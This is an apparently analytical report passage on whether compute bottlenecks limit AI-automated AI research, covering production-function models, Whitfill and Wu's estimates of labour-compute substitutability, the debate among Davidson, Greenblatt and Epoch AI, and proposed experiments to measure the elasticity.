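The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers concern network design and scaling. Much recent progress came from other sources and may depend less on scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han tested how much improvements in data had contributed. They took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models that combined these designs and collections in different ways, using up to 10^19 calculations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

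Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is a third of the product of the separate gains. Because every year's comparison used the same training compute, these savings did not require larger training runs.

The gains from data curation may shrink at the frontier. A small model can retain little and benefits greatly from well-chosen text, whereas a large one can absorb poor text along with the good. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at small scale but did harm once there was enough compute. Curation is also limited because most of these datasets are drawn from the same web crawl. On the other hand, small-scale tests may undervalue better model designs. Patel and Han think these designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs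 possible. A developer whose runs had stopped growing would benefit less from this.

For post-training, Epoch AI lists estimates of 5- to 30-fold savings from individual innovations. It estimates a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks from early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Forethought found no study that measures how post-training gains change with scale.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, appears to need a minimum scale, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes the method's recent success partly to base models becoming good enough to succeed some of the time from the start. Forethought adds that small models level off at much lower performance than large ones under this kind of training. Leading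 developers have already passed the minimum scale, but the evidence doesn't show whether further gains from reinforcement learning would require still larger models.

Even less is known about algorithmic gains in inference. Gundlach and colleagues measured savings in training compute, as did Patel and Han, so both sets of figures leave out techniques that reduce only the compute needed to run a model.

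### When compute keeps its usual growth

If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, scale-dependent gains continue, and any speed-up from AI research comes on top of them. Two rates from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough comparison with a freeze. Suppose that the yearly 2.5-fold gain at the frontier consists of a 1.5-fold gain that needs no growth in compute and a remainder that comes from larger training runs, and that AI speeds up only the 1.5-fold part. The table shows the overall pace of progress as a multiple of the old pace.

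| Speed-up of the gains that don't need growing compute | Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Training compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

With compute fixed, AI would have to make this research about six times faster to maintain the old pace. If none of the 2.5-fold gain had depended on scale, a 2.6-fold speed-up would have been enough. With compute growing as usual, scale dependence doesn't slow progress, but it reduces how much AI can speed it up. Making research ten times faster makes overall progress 2.5 times as fast, compared with 4.4 times without scale dependence.

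These figures leave out any new scale-dependent method that AI might discover. In the invented example, finding the better method at a million units of compute immediately cuts the compute needed 16-fold, which is more than a year of progress at the old pace. Forethought argues that the largest training runs may open up whole groups of methods that were useless at earlier scales. If so, the slow progress measured in small models is a poor guide to what AI researchers could find at the frontier, even with a fixed stock of chips.

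## Researchers and experiments as substitutes or complements

How much AI researchers could discover with a fixed stock of chips depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. Both sides of the dispute over compute bottlenecks have based their arguments on the same production function.

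### The production formula

For research effort *R*, experimental compute *E* and cognitive labour *L*, the formula is

R = [αE^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

All three quantities equal 1 today, so *L* = 100 means a hundred times today's cognitive labour. Doubling both labour and compute doubles *R*. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of research effort with respect to experimental compute at today's mix of inputs. With α = 0.5, one per cent more compute adds about half a per cent to research effort, and so does one per cent more labour.

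The substitution parameter ρ determines what happens when the mix of researchers and compute changes a lot. It sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which the formula assumes is the same at every mix. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, relate σ to what a company buys. If σ is 0.7 and researchers' pay rises 10 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by about 7 per cent.

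When σ is above 1 (ρ is positive), labour and experiments are substitutes. At σ = 2 and α = 0.5, a hundred times as much labour on the same chips multiplies research effort by 30, and researchers would make some progress even with no experiments.

At σ = 1 (ρ = 0), the formula becomes R = E^α × L^(1 − α), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Research then needs some of both inputs, but enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. With α = 0.5, every hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by ten.

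When σ is below 1 (ρ is negative), the inputs are complements, and a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on research effort.

### The ceiling

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as labour grows. At ρ = −0.4, it is 0.40 for ten times today's labour and 0.16 for a hundred times. As L^ρ approaches zero, only the compute term remains, so with *E* held at 1, *R* approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ).

Tom Davidson's Forethought note on compute bottlenecks assumes α = 0.5. The table shows research effort as a multiple of today's, using that value and holding experimental compute fixed.

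| Cognitive labour (today = 1) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

Unless ρ is very low, the ceiling on the pace of research matters only after labour has grown a great deal. With ten times as much labour, it makes little difference whether ρ is −0.4 or 0. With a hundred times as much, the pace rises 3.9-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 10-fold if ρ is 0. With 100,000 times as much, it rises 5.5-fold and 316-fold respectively. Forethought's limit of about thirty times the present pace corresponds to ρ = −0.2, and a thousandfold increase in labour gets only a third of the way to that limit.

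If the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to research effort, these figures are also values of the algorithmic multiplier *m* just after labour increases, before further improvements get harder to find. Even a low ceiling then allows a large speed-up. If algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year and training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, *m* = 5.7 makes overall AI progress about three times as fast. If training compute stopped growing, keeping the old pace would require *m* = 2.4, so a ceiling of 2 would be too low.

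The ceiling also rises in proportion to experimental compute, *E*, because doubling both inputs doubles *R*. If *E* grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does, a ceiling of 5.7 passes 30 in less than two years. Some of that rise only offsets the growing difficulty of research, since laboratories had to expand their research effort every year just to keep efficiency tripling.

The ceilings depend heavily on α. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59 to 75 per cent of what leading AI companies spend on research. In a competitive market an input's elasticity equals its share of spending, so α would be about two-thirds. The ceiling then falls from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2 and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4. At ρ = 0 there is still no ceiling, but a hundred times as much labour multiplies research effort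 by only 4.6.

### Epoch AI's bottleneck argument

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that compute would stop a software intelligence explosion. It concedes that if researchers' effort were the only input to research, Epoch AI's earlier estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find would make such an explosion about as likely as not. But researchers also need data from experiments.

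The evidence for this premise is correlational. Among the kinds of software that Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI takes this to suggest that experiments matter, but acknowledges that it can't show how far labour could replace them.

If labour and experiments are complements, an acceleration driven by software lasts only until compute runs short, and continuing it then requires more chips. How soon compute runs short depends on σ. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looked at other industries, where inputs are commonly complements, and used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing as an example. It argued that at this value the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

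The manufacturing estimate comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), which studies how readily manufacturers replace workers with capital such as machinery. It uses data on individual plants to account for both changes in each plant's mix of workers and capital and shifts in production between plants that rely more on one or the other. The combined elasticity had stayed at about 0.7 since 1970. The version published in *Econometrica* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and finds a slight decline since the early 1970s. Epoch AI cited the older version, but the newer one would have helped its case because a lower elasticity lowers the ceiling. With α = 0.5, the ceiling is about 5 at σ = 0.7 and 2 at σ = 0.5.

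It isn't clear how Epoch AI reached "less than an order of magnitude". Davidson couldn't trace the claim, so he reconstructed the argument from the ceiling on the speed of progress. He rounds ρ to −0.4, which limits progress to about six times its present speed. He adds that progress slows again near the limit because ideas keep getting harder to find. But a limit on speed doesn't limit the total gain to a factor of ten. At five times the old pace, efficiency that used to triple in a year would rise tenfold in five months.

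The claim is easier to defend if it is about acceleration. Suppose AI labour grows in step with algorithmic efficiency. At ρ = −0.4, one per cent more labour initially adds 0.5 per cent to research effort. Once labour has grown tenfold, a further one per cent adds only 0.28 per cent, and after a hundredfold increase it adds 0.14 per cent. If each round of improvements was at first just enough to make the next one faster, the acceleration would end before labour had grown tenfold.

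Epoch AI also points out that scientists have already automated much of their work with software libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, AI coding tools, and that no explosion of progress followed. This suggests that the tasks within research are complements, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't directly show how research labour as a whole combines with experiments. It concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely by default, though the evidence is too poor to rule out that AI research is an exception, with σ of 1 or more.

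### From factories to AI research

Davidson accepts that a negative ρ would imply a ceiling, but doubts that figures from other industries apply to AI research. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

Most of these estimates measure how output responds soon after the inputs change, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Over the long run, Cobb-Douglas describes economic growth well. In 2003, the economist Charles Jones suggested that this is because firms lack the equipment to use labour that suddenly becomes plentiful, but in time invent methods of production that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in this way within days or weeks.

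A sceptic can answer that new ways of doing research also need testing, and that tests take chips and time however fast the researchers think. The long-run record also comes from economies whose capital kept growing, so it doesn't show what unlimited labour can do with a fixed stock of capital. This second reply is weaker when the stock of chips is growing 2.6-fold a year.

Davidson describes an extreme case where unlimited AI workers replace experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He says this obviously isn't feasible, but takes it as proof that labour can in principle replace compute entirely. The example proves little about AI workers, because they run on chips and would use far more compute to work through an experiment in thought than to run it.

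Extrapolation is a more serious problem. Economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, but a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Over a twofold range, very different values of ρ give almost the same research effort. With α = 0.5, doubling labour on fixed compute multiplies research effort by 1.33 at ρ = −1, by 1.38 at ρ = −0.4 and by 1.41 at ρ = 0.

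The same difficulty affects Cunningham and colleagues' proposal to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No manager could reliably tell a 1.38-fold gain from a 1.41-fold gain, yet the first implies a ceiling of 5.7 and the second implies no ceiling. But uncertainty about extrapolation doesn't favour either side. Substitution could also become harder as labour outgrows compute, in which case a measured σ of 0.7 would overstate the ceiling.

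Studies of factories measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which Lifland and Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how fast AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times as fast. If ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, even unlimited labour of any quality couldn't make algorithmic research six times as fast, so the median guess is inconsistent with those values.

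A sceptic would doubt the guess because the best researchers may owe some of their success to getting compute ahead of their colleagues, an advantage they couldn't all have at once. The deeper disagreement is about what intelligence contributes. If one brilliant researcher is equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, greater intelligence only adds to *L* and doesn't raise the ceiling. If brilliant researchers learn more from each experiment, greater intelligence has the same effect as a larger *E* and raises the ceiling, as cheaper experiments would. Cunningham and colleagues think it is "not obvious" what the research function looks like, partly because nobody understands these returns to intelligence well.

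Davidson puts more weight on the ceilings themselves, which he thinks are too low. He considers a maximum speed-up of less than 10 times implausible and one of less than 30 times somewhat implausible. He draws on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent of a smaller experiment. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

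This range is a judgement about how fast research could go, expressed as a value of ρ, so it isn't independent evidence for that judgement. It also depends on α. If α is two-thirds, a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. Davidson himself thinks a sceptic could reasonably accept a low maximum speed.

He also argues that the formula treats research as limited by its weakest link, while developers need only one working route to better AI. That route might be extrapolating from small experiments, improving scaffolding, or using AI-generated data. Each route has its own ρ, and developers would choose the one that makes the best use of abundant labour. The sceptic could reply that Oberfield and Raval's manufacturing estimate already includes the shift of production towards plants that suit the new mix of inputs, and it still came out below 1.

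Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines one as an increase of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. This is a demanding test, since an increase of that size takes more than four years with algorithmic efficiency tripling and training compute growing 4.5-fold each year.

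If all of it had to come from algorithms, and their efficiency had been tripling each year, *m* would have to average about 10.5 over the year. At ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5 this is impossible, and at ρ = −0.2 it would take more than a thousand times today's labour, even if improvements got no harder to find. If efficiency had already been rising tenfold a year, an average *m* of 5 would be enough, which is just below the ceiling at ρ = −0.4. Someone can think a software intelligence explosion in this sense is unlikely and still expect AI research to double or triple the pace of AI progress.

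### Greenblatt's reversal

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, challenged the formula by applying it in reverse. With α = 0.5, the formula is symmetric in labour and compute, so if unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 5.7 on fixed compute, unlimited compute can also multiply it by at most 5.7 with a fixed staff. Greenblatt imagines AI companies with all their present employees but no computer except a man with an abacus. According to the formula, modern chips, which are about 10^16 times as fast, would make these companies' research less than six times as fast.

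Davidson replied that equal weights make sense only when neither input is extremely scarce. Today, companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and researchers keep asking for more compute, so both inputs are evidently still valuable. In the abacus world, an extra researcher would be worth almost nothing, and compute would obviously be the bottleneck.

That resolves the imaginary case, but the real history is harder to explain. Greenblatt estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, while research labour grew by three or four. If both inputs had equal weight in 2012 and ρ was −0.4, compute would have become so plentiful by the end of that period that one per cent more of it would add only 0.01 to 0.02 per cent to research effort, and companies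 would have little reason to buy more for experiments. Davidson found this a compelling argument against the simple formula and another reason to put ρ above −0.2.

A sceptic can respond by changing what *E* counts. Whitfill and Wu consider a version in which *E* is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that this number hardly rose over the period and may well have fallen. By this measure, compute never became superfluous, and companies had to spend more on it just to keep *E* constant. Whitfill and Wu find that researchers and experiments are substitutes when *E* measures raw compute and complements when it counts near-frontier experiments.

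Davidson objects that if near-frontier experiments were a real bottleneck, their declining number should have slowed algorithmic progress over the past ten years. This doesn't quite follow, because research staff grew over that period. At ρ = −0.4, ten times as much labour with the same number of experiments still multiplies research effort by 2.4.

Another of Greenblatt's thought experiments applies to either definition. In it, a company has all of OpenAI's resources, but its employees are aliens who think ten times more slowly than people, and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt thinks this company might be ten times slower than OpenAI. If so, it would be surprising if employees who thought ten times faster than people, and were all as good as OpenAI's best, made hardly any difference, because the benefits of faster and better thinking would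 have to run out at almost exactly the human level.

The formula does imply such a bend. At ρ = −0.4, cutting labour to a hundredth makes research 26 times slower, while a hundred times as much labour makes it only 3.9 times faster. A sceptic can explain that the bend lies close to today's mix of inputs because companies chose that mix. If they had found extra researchers far more useful than extra chips, they would have hired more researchers and bought fewer chips. A company of slow aliens would likewise have bought fewer chips, and the bend would have been at the aliens' level.

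### Alternatives to the formula

Greenblatt suggested a lopsided relationship between compute and labour that would keep a low ceiling and avoid the absurd abacus result. More compute would always speed up research, while labour could multiply the pace only up to a cap that hardly depends on compute. He finds this somewhat plausible, though it has the odd consequence that if compute and labour grew in step, extra labour would eventually add nothing.

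The production formula describes research effort at a single moment, whereas a feedback loop develops over time. For changes over time, Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation used here it is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast of a compute slowdown used the same equation with *E* in place of *R*. The production formula is compatible with this equation because its value of *R* can be substituted directly. One alternative omits the production formula and multiplies powers of *E* and *L*, with better algorithms making both inputs more productive. This version has no ceiling, and whether progress accelerates depends on the exponents.

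A sceptic can object that multiplying the inputs is the Cobb-Douglas case again, so this version assumes, without showing, that compute is not a hard bottleneck. Still, the equation makes clear that a ceiling may not be permanent, since it rises as research proceeds if better algorithms allow more useful experiments on the same chips.

Jones's model also has weaknesses. He wrote it for whole economies, where inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that it sets no hard limit on how many researchers can work in parallel, so it implies that a sudden, enormous increase in AI researchers would produce almost unlimited progress at once. In reality, experiments take time to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

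The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version that combines research effort with current software quality in a constant-elasticity formula with a negative ρ. In this version, a sudden burst of research effort can't improve the software much at once, but the formula is harder to estimate from data.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the simple Jones model treats quality as interchangeable with quantity. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many complementary tasks (σ = 0.61). AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest.

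If AI can do a share *s* of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort to at most (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the human staff would achieve alone. This limit is about 6 times when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90 per cent. The limit rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks, even with a σ in the range Oberfield and Raval found for manufacturing.

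Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of the model, so the model's rising ceiling does not directly answer Epoch AI. One could include experimental compute by treating running experiments as a task that AI labour can never take over. If that task kept a fixed weight in research, the ceiling would stop rising once AI could do every other research task.

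## Estimates of substitutability from AI companies' data

Estimates of σ for AI research based on manufacturing data and thought experiments range from about 0.5 to above 1. AI companies' purchases provide more direct evidence. A company that minimizes the cost of a given amount of research shifts towards whichever input becomes cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how easily one input can replace the other.

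If the price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay and a company responds by using twice as much compute per researcher, σ is 1. If it uses four times as much, σ is 2, and if it uses only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5. σ can also be inferred from how compute's share of spending changes. When σ is 1, the share stays the same, because twice the compute at half the price costs the same as before. As compute gets cheaper, its share rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1.

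### Four companies from 2014 to 2024

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of this kind for AI research. They covered DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, in each case up to 2024. Their basic equation, in the notation used here, is

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where *w* is pay per employee and *p* is the price of compute per calculation. Each company has its own constant, so lasting differences between, say, DeepMind and DeepSeek don't affect σ. The estimate depends on how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper.

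Whitfill and Wu's data involved a good deal of guesswork. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a company database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They based pay on the staff costs in DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018. They filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was always 40 per cent of total pay. They based the price of compute on cloud rental rates for the chips each company was probably using in each year, adjusted for the chips' speed.

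Research compute was the least reliable variable. Whitfill and Wu estimated it as a third of the total training compute of the models each company released in a year. The news outlet The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. They also assumed that AI systems did no research before 2025, so *L* counts only people.

With these data, the equation gives σ = 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes.

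In a second version, Whitfill and Wu count experiments near the size of a company's largest training runs instead of total research compute. The number of such experiments is proportional to *E*/*T*, and the equation becomes

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments rises with them.

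The table shows both estimates and several checks on them. The errors in brackets also account for Whitfill and Wu's uncertainty about their data, except in the last row.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
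| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in pay | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row addresses a possible confusion of cause and effect. If researchers become more productive for some unrelated reason, companies may both pay them more and give them more compute. To avoid this problem, Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the change in relative pay predicted by local wages for skilled workers, which an AI company hardly influences. This changed the estimates little, but in the estimate with near-frontier experiments, local wages predict relative pay too weakly for the check to be very informative.

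Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, while the main estimate is above it. The lower estimate implies a high ceiling on research effort, about 325 times the present level if α is 0.5, or 30 times if α is two-thirds. The data from 2020 onwards also do not show that labour and compute are substitutes, since the 95 per cent interval, about 0.2 to 2.7, includes values below 1.

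The low estimates are equally imprecise. With the larger error estimate, the interval around −0.10 extends up to 0.72, so it includes the manufacturing estimate of 0.7.

### How the same spending gives opposite answers

A hypothetical company with growth rates close to recent trends shows where the contradiction comes from. Each year, its staff grows 2.5-fold at constant pay, its training compute and research compute both grow 4.5-fold, and the price of compute falls by a third.

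Compute per researcher then rises 1.8-fold a year, while the price of researchers relative to compute rises 1.5-fold. σ is therefore ln 1.8 / ln 1.5, or about 1.45.

σ can instead be estimated by counting near-frontier experiments. Each one takes 4.5 times as many calculations as a year earlier, at two-thirds of the price per calculation, so its price triples. The company can run as many experiments as before, but it has 2.5 times as many researchers to share them. Experiments per researcher therefore fall by a factor of 2.5 in response to a tripling in price, which gives a σ of ln 2.5 / ln 3, or about 0.83.

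Both calculations use the same budget, in which the company's spending on research compute triples each year while its wage bill grows 2.5-fold, so compute takes a rising share. That rise means the company is replacing researchers with compute if compute is getting cheaper, but it means the company can't replace experiments with researchers if experiments are getting more expensive.

More accurate spending records wouldn't show which description is right. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, write that, data quality aside, it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute increases with training compute. The answer depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

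The choice between the two versions matters a great deal if compute grows without accelerating. If total research compute is the right measure and σ is below 1, a growing stock of chips keeps raising the ceiling on research effort. If near-frontier experiments are the right measure, the ceiling does not rise as long as training runs grow as fast as research compute. A company could still raise it by keeping its training runs the same size and using the new chips for experiments.

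### Problems with the near-frontier estimate

The invented company's σ of 0.83 is far above Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate, and it implies a much higher ceiling, about 30 times the present pace at α = 0.5. The way Whitfill and Wu estimated the equation may explain part of the difference.

Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that the resulting estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the fit looks almost perfect (an R² of 0.98).

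In theory, the coefficient on ln *T* must equal 1 − σ. Whitfill and Wu let it take whatever value fitted best and estimated σ only from the coefficient on relative pay. If σ really were −0.10, the coefficient on ln *T* would be 1.10. In their data, this would mean that, at given prices, companies employ slightly fewer people as their training compute grows. In the calculation for the invented company, the two coefficients are linked as the theory requires, and experiments and researchers turn out to be mild complements.

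Adding training compute to the basic equation changes σ from 2.58 to about zero. This favours the near-frontier version, because the addition should have made no difference if the basic equation were right. In an early version of the work, Whitfill and Wu preferred the near-frontier estimate for this reason, but admitted that the added variable could make the estimate worse if both equations are wrong. The published paper doesn't choose between them, and notes that the version with total compute has the better data.

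### Pay, prices and hiring

Readers of the early version raised several objections to the data. One reader pointed out that AI companies by then paid staff mainly in equity, which had become hundreds of times more valuable since 2017. If equity made up a growing share of pay, pay rose faster than Whitfill and Wu's fixed 40 per cent rule implies.

Even a moderate error of this kind can remove the contradiction. If the invented company's pay rises 20 per cent a year instead of staying constant, its wage bill triples each year, as does its spending on compute. The shares then stay constant, and σ is 1 under either measure of compute. If pay rises faster still, the results reverse, and total compute indicates complements while near-frontier experiments indicate substitutes.

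The actual gap between growth in compute spending and growth in staff may be wider than in the example. Ho and Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Pay would have had to rise by 57 per cent a year to keep the shares of spending on compute and staff constant. However, a company's total spending on compute may also include chips that serve customers.

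The same reader suspected that some companies got compute on special terms. Amazon, for instance, invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and the two may not have traded compute at market prices. Hiring may also cost more than the wages themselves, because managers can train and supervise only so many new people at once. If the compute discounts and hiring costs grew over time, then, as with unrecorded pay, compute's share of true costs would have risen less than it did in the data, and both estimates should be closer to 1.

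Whitfill and Wu agreed that costs may not rise in proportion to quantities, and that this would bias σ. They suggested adding the previous year's staff to the equation to partly account for slow hiring, and allowing for bulk discounts on chips.

Their method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, which the reader doubted. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. A company minimising its costs would then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute, but he estimated the actual ratio at 0.28, a ninefold discrepancy. In reply, Whitfill and Wu cited a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7. If OpenAI resembles Anthropic, this reduces the discrepancy to about 3.5-fold.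 Cunningham and colleagues point out that even when a company doesn't minimise its costs, its spending shows what it believes each input is worth.

### Which compute counts as research

Companies also buy compute for reasons unrelated to current research. Larger models have brought in more revenue since ChatGPT, and a company may also stockpile chips to use once AI can do its research. The fixed ratio makes this problem worse, because a company's decision to train a larger model that it can sell to customers appears in Whitfill and Wu's data as a shift towards research compute.

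Later evidence conflicts with the ratio of research to training compute that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training of released models made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. If everything else counts as research, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research as on final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed a third as much.

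Some of the conflict probably comes from definitions, since companies may count trial runs and unreleased models as training. But Whitfill and Wu's estimates of research compute are also far too low. A critic calculated that their method implies OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute in 2023 and 2024, when the company is known to have spent at least $1 billion.

Whitfill and Wu replied that understating research compute by a constant factor would not affect their estimate of substitutability. If true research compute was always 30 times their figure, for example, the constant in their equation would absorb the error. The estimate would change only if the size of the error varied with the relative price of compute. They agreed that the discrepancy should still make people less certain of the results.

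The error would change over time in this way if experiments took up a growing share of compute. If the invented company's research compute grows sixfold a year while its training runs grow 4.5-fold, the estimate of σ rises from 1.45 to 2.2 using total compute and falls from 0.83 to 0.57 using near-frontier experiments. Denain and Wu have only one period for each company, so their figures can't show whether the share has changed.

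Better algorithms also affect the price of compute. If an algorithm lets the same chips run more useful experiments, research compute has become cheaper by more than rental rates indicate. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year and experiments benefit fully, the invented company's σ for total compute drops from 1.45 to 1.13, because price and quantity both change by more. The figure for near-frontier experiments stays the same, since better algorithms make the largest training runs more productive too. Whitfill and Wu accepted this argument. The estimate of 0.89 in the table also comes from a change in how they calculated the price of compute, but the paper doesn't describe the change.

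Even a perfect estimate for 2014 to 2024 might not apply later. The companies could hire more people, but not people who thought 30 times as fast, so we can't infer the value of such speed from their choices. Whitfill and Wu also agreed that σ may change over time. If it fell from above 1 to below 1 as AI labour became abundant, research could accelerate for a while and then run into a compute bottleneck.

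### Experiments that would measure σ

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues called the 2025 findings inconclusive and listed no other estimate of how easily labour and experimental compute replace each other. Epoch AI has newer breakdowns of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, but it can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

The most reliable method Cunningham and colleagues propose is for a company to assign random amounts of labour and experimental compute to its research teams and compare their progress. Random assignment would prevent a good idea or a year of generous funding from raising both inputs at once. It would also remove the need to guess wages and chip prices. The drawback is that some teams would have to work with far too few people or chips.

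Ho and Whitfill suggest a simpler experiment that randomises only the compute budgets of individual researchers. Small changes in budget would be enough to estimate how valuable compute is at the present mix (α), but estimating σ would require a much wider range. They also want to test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The results would help determine whether to count total compute or near-frontier experiments, but a test at the largest scale requires as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

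Cunningham and colleagues mention AI labour as a cheaper replacement for human labour in the randomised trial. A company may also be able to give a team a hundred times as many AI agents, which it can't easily do with people. Doubling labour has almost the same effect whether σ is 0.7 or 1, but a hundredfold increase would make the difference much easier to detect. The result would be harder to interpret, though, because if progress levelled off, the cause might be a shortage of compute or the agents' inability to do some part of the research.

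The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much faster progress would be with double the researchers, double the compute, or double both. The survey has to include the last question because doubling both inputs may not double progress. Suppose a manager answers 1.3 times for either input alone and 1.7 times for both. The equal answers for the single inputs imply α = 0.5, and combining them with the answer for both gives σ of about 0.94. If the manager instead answers 1.8 times for both, σ drops to about 0.62, and the ceiling on research effort falls from roughly 50,000 times the present level to 3 times.

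Questions about larger changes are less sensitive to such small differences, but managers would have to imagine something they have never seen. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports a precedent, interviews in which AI researchers guessed how much a 900-fold increase in labour would speed up AI progress.

These guesses imply values of σ. Forethought doubles the mean guess to get the speed-up of software alone. Doubling the guesses in the same way gives a range of 4 to 40, with a middle value of 10. If α is 0.5, the middle value implies a σ of about 0.83, and the range implies a σ between 0.68 and 1.05. If α is two-thirds, the middle value implies a σ of about 1, and the ceiling disappears.

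## Getting more research out of the same compute

An elasticity of substitution measures how well labour can replace compute in research, but not how AI researchers would make that substitution in practice. With a given stock of chips, they could waste less computing time, learn more from each experiment, or turn to research that needs few experiments. Better algorithms might also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

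### What AI researchers expect

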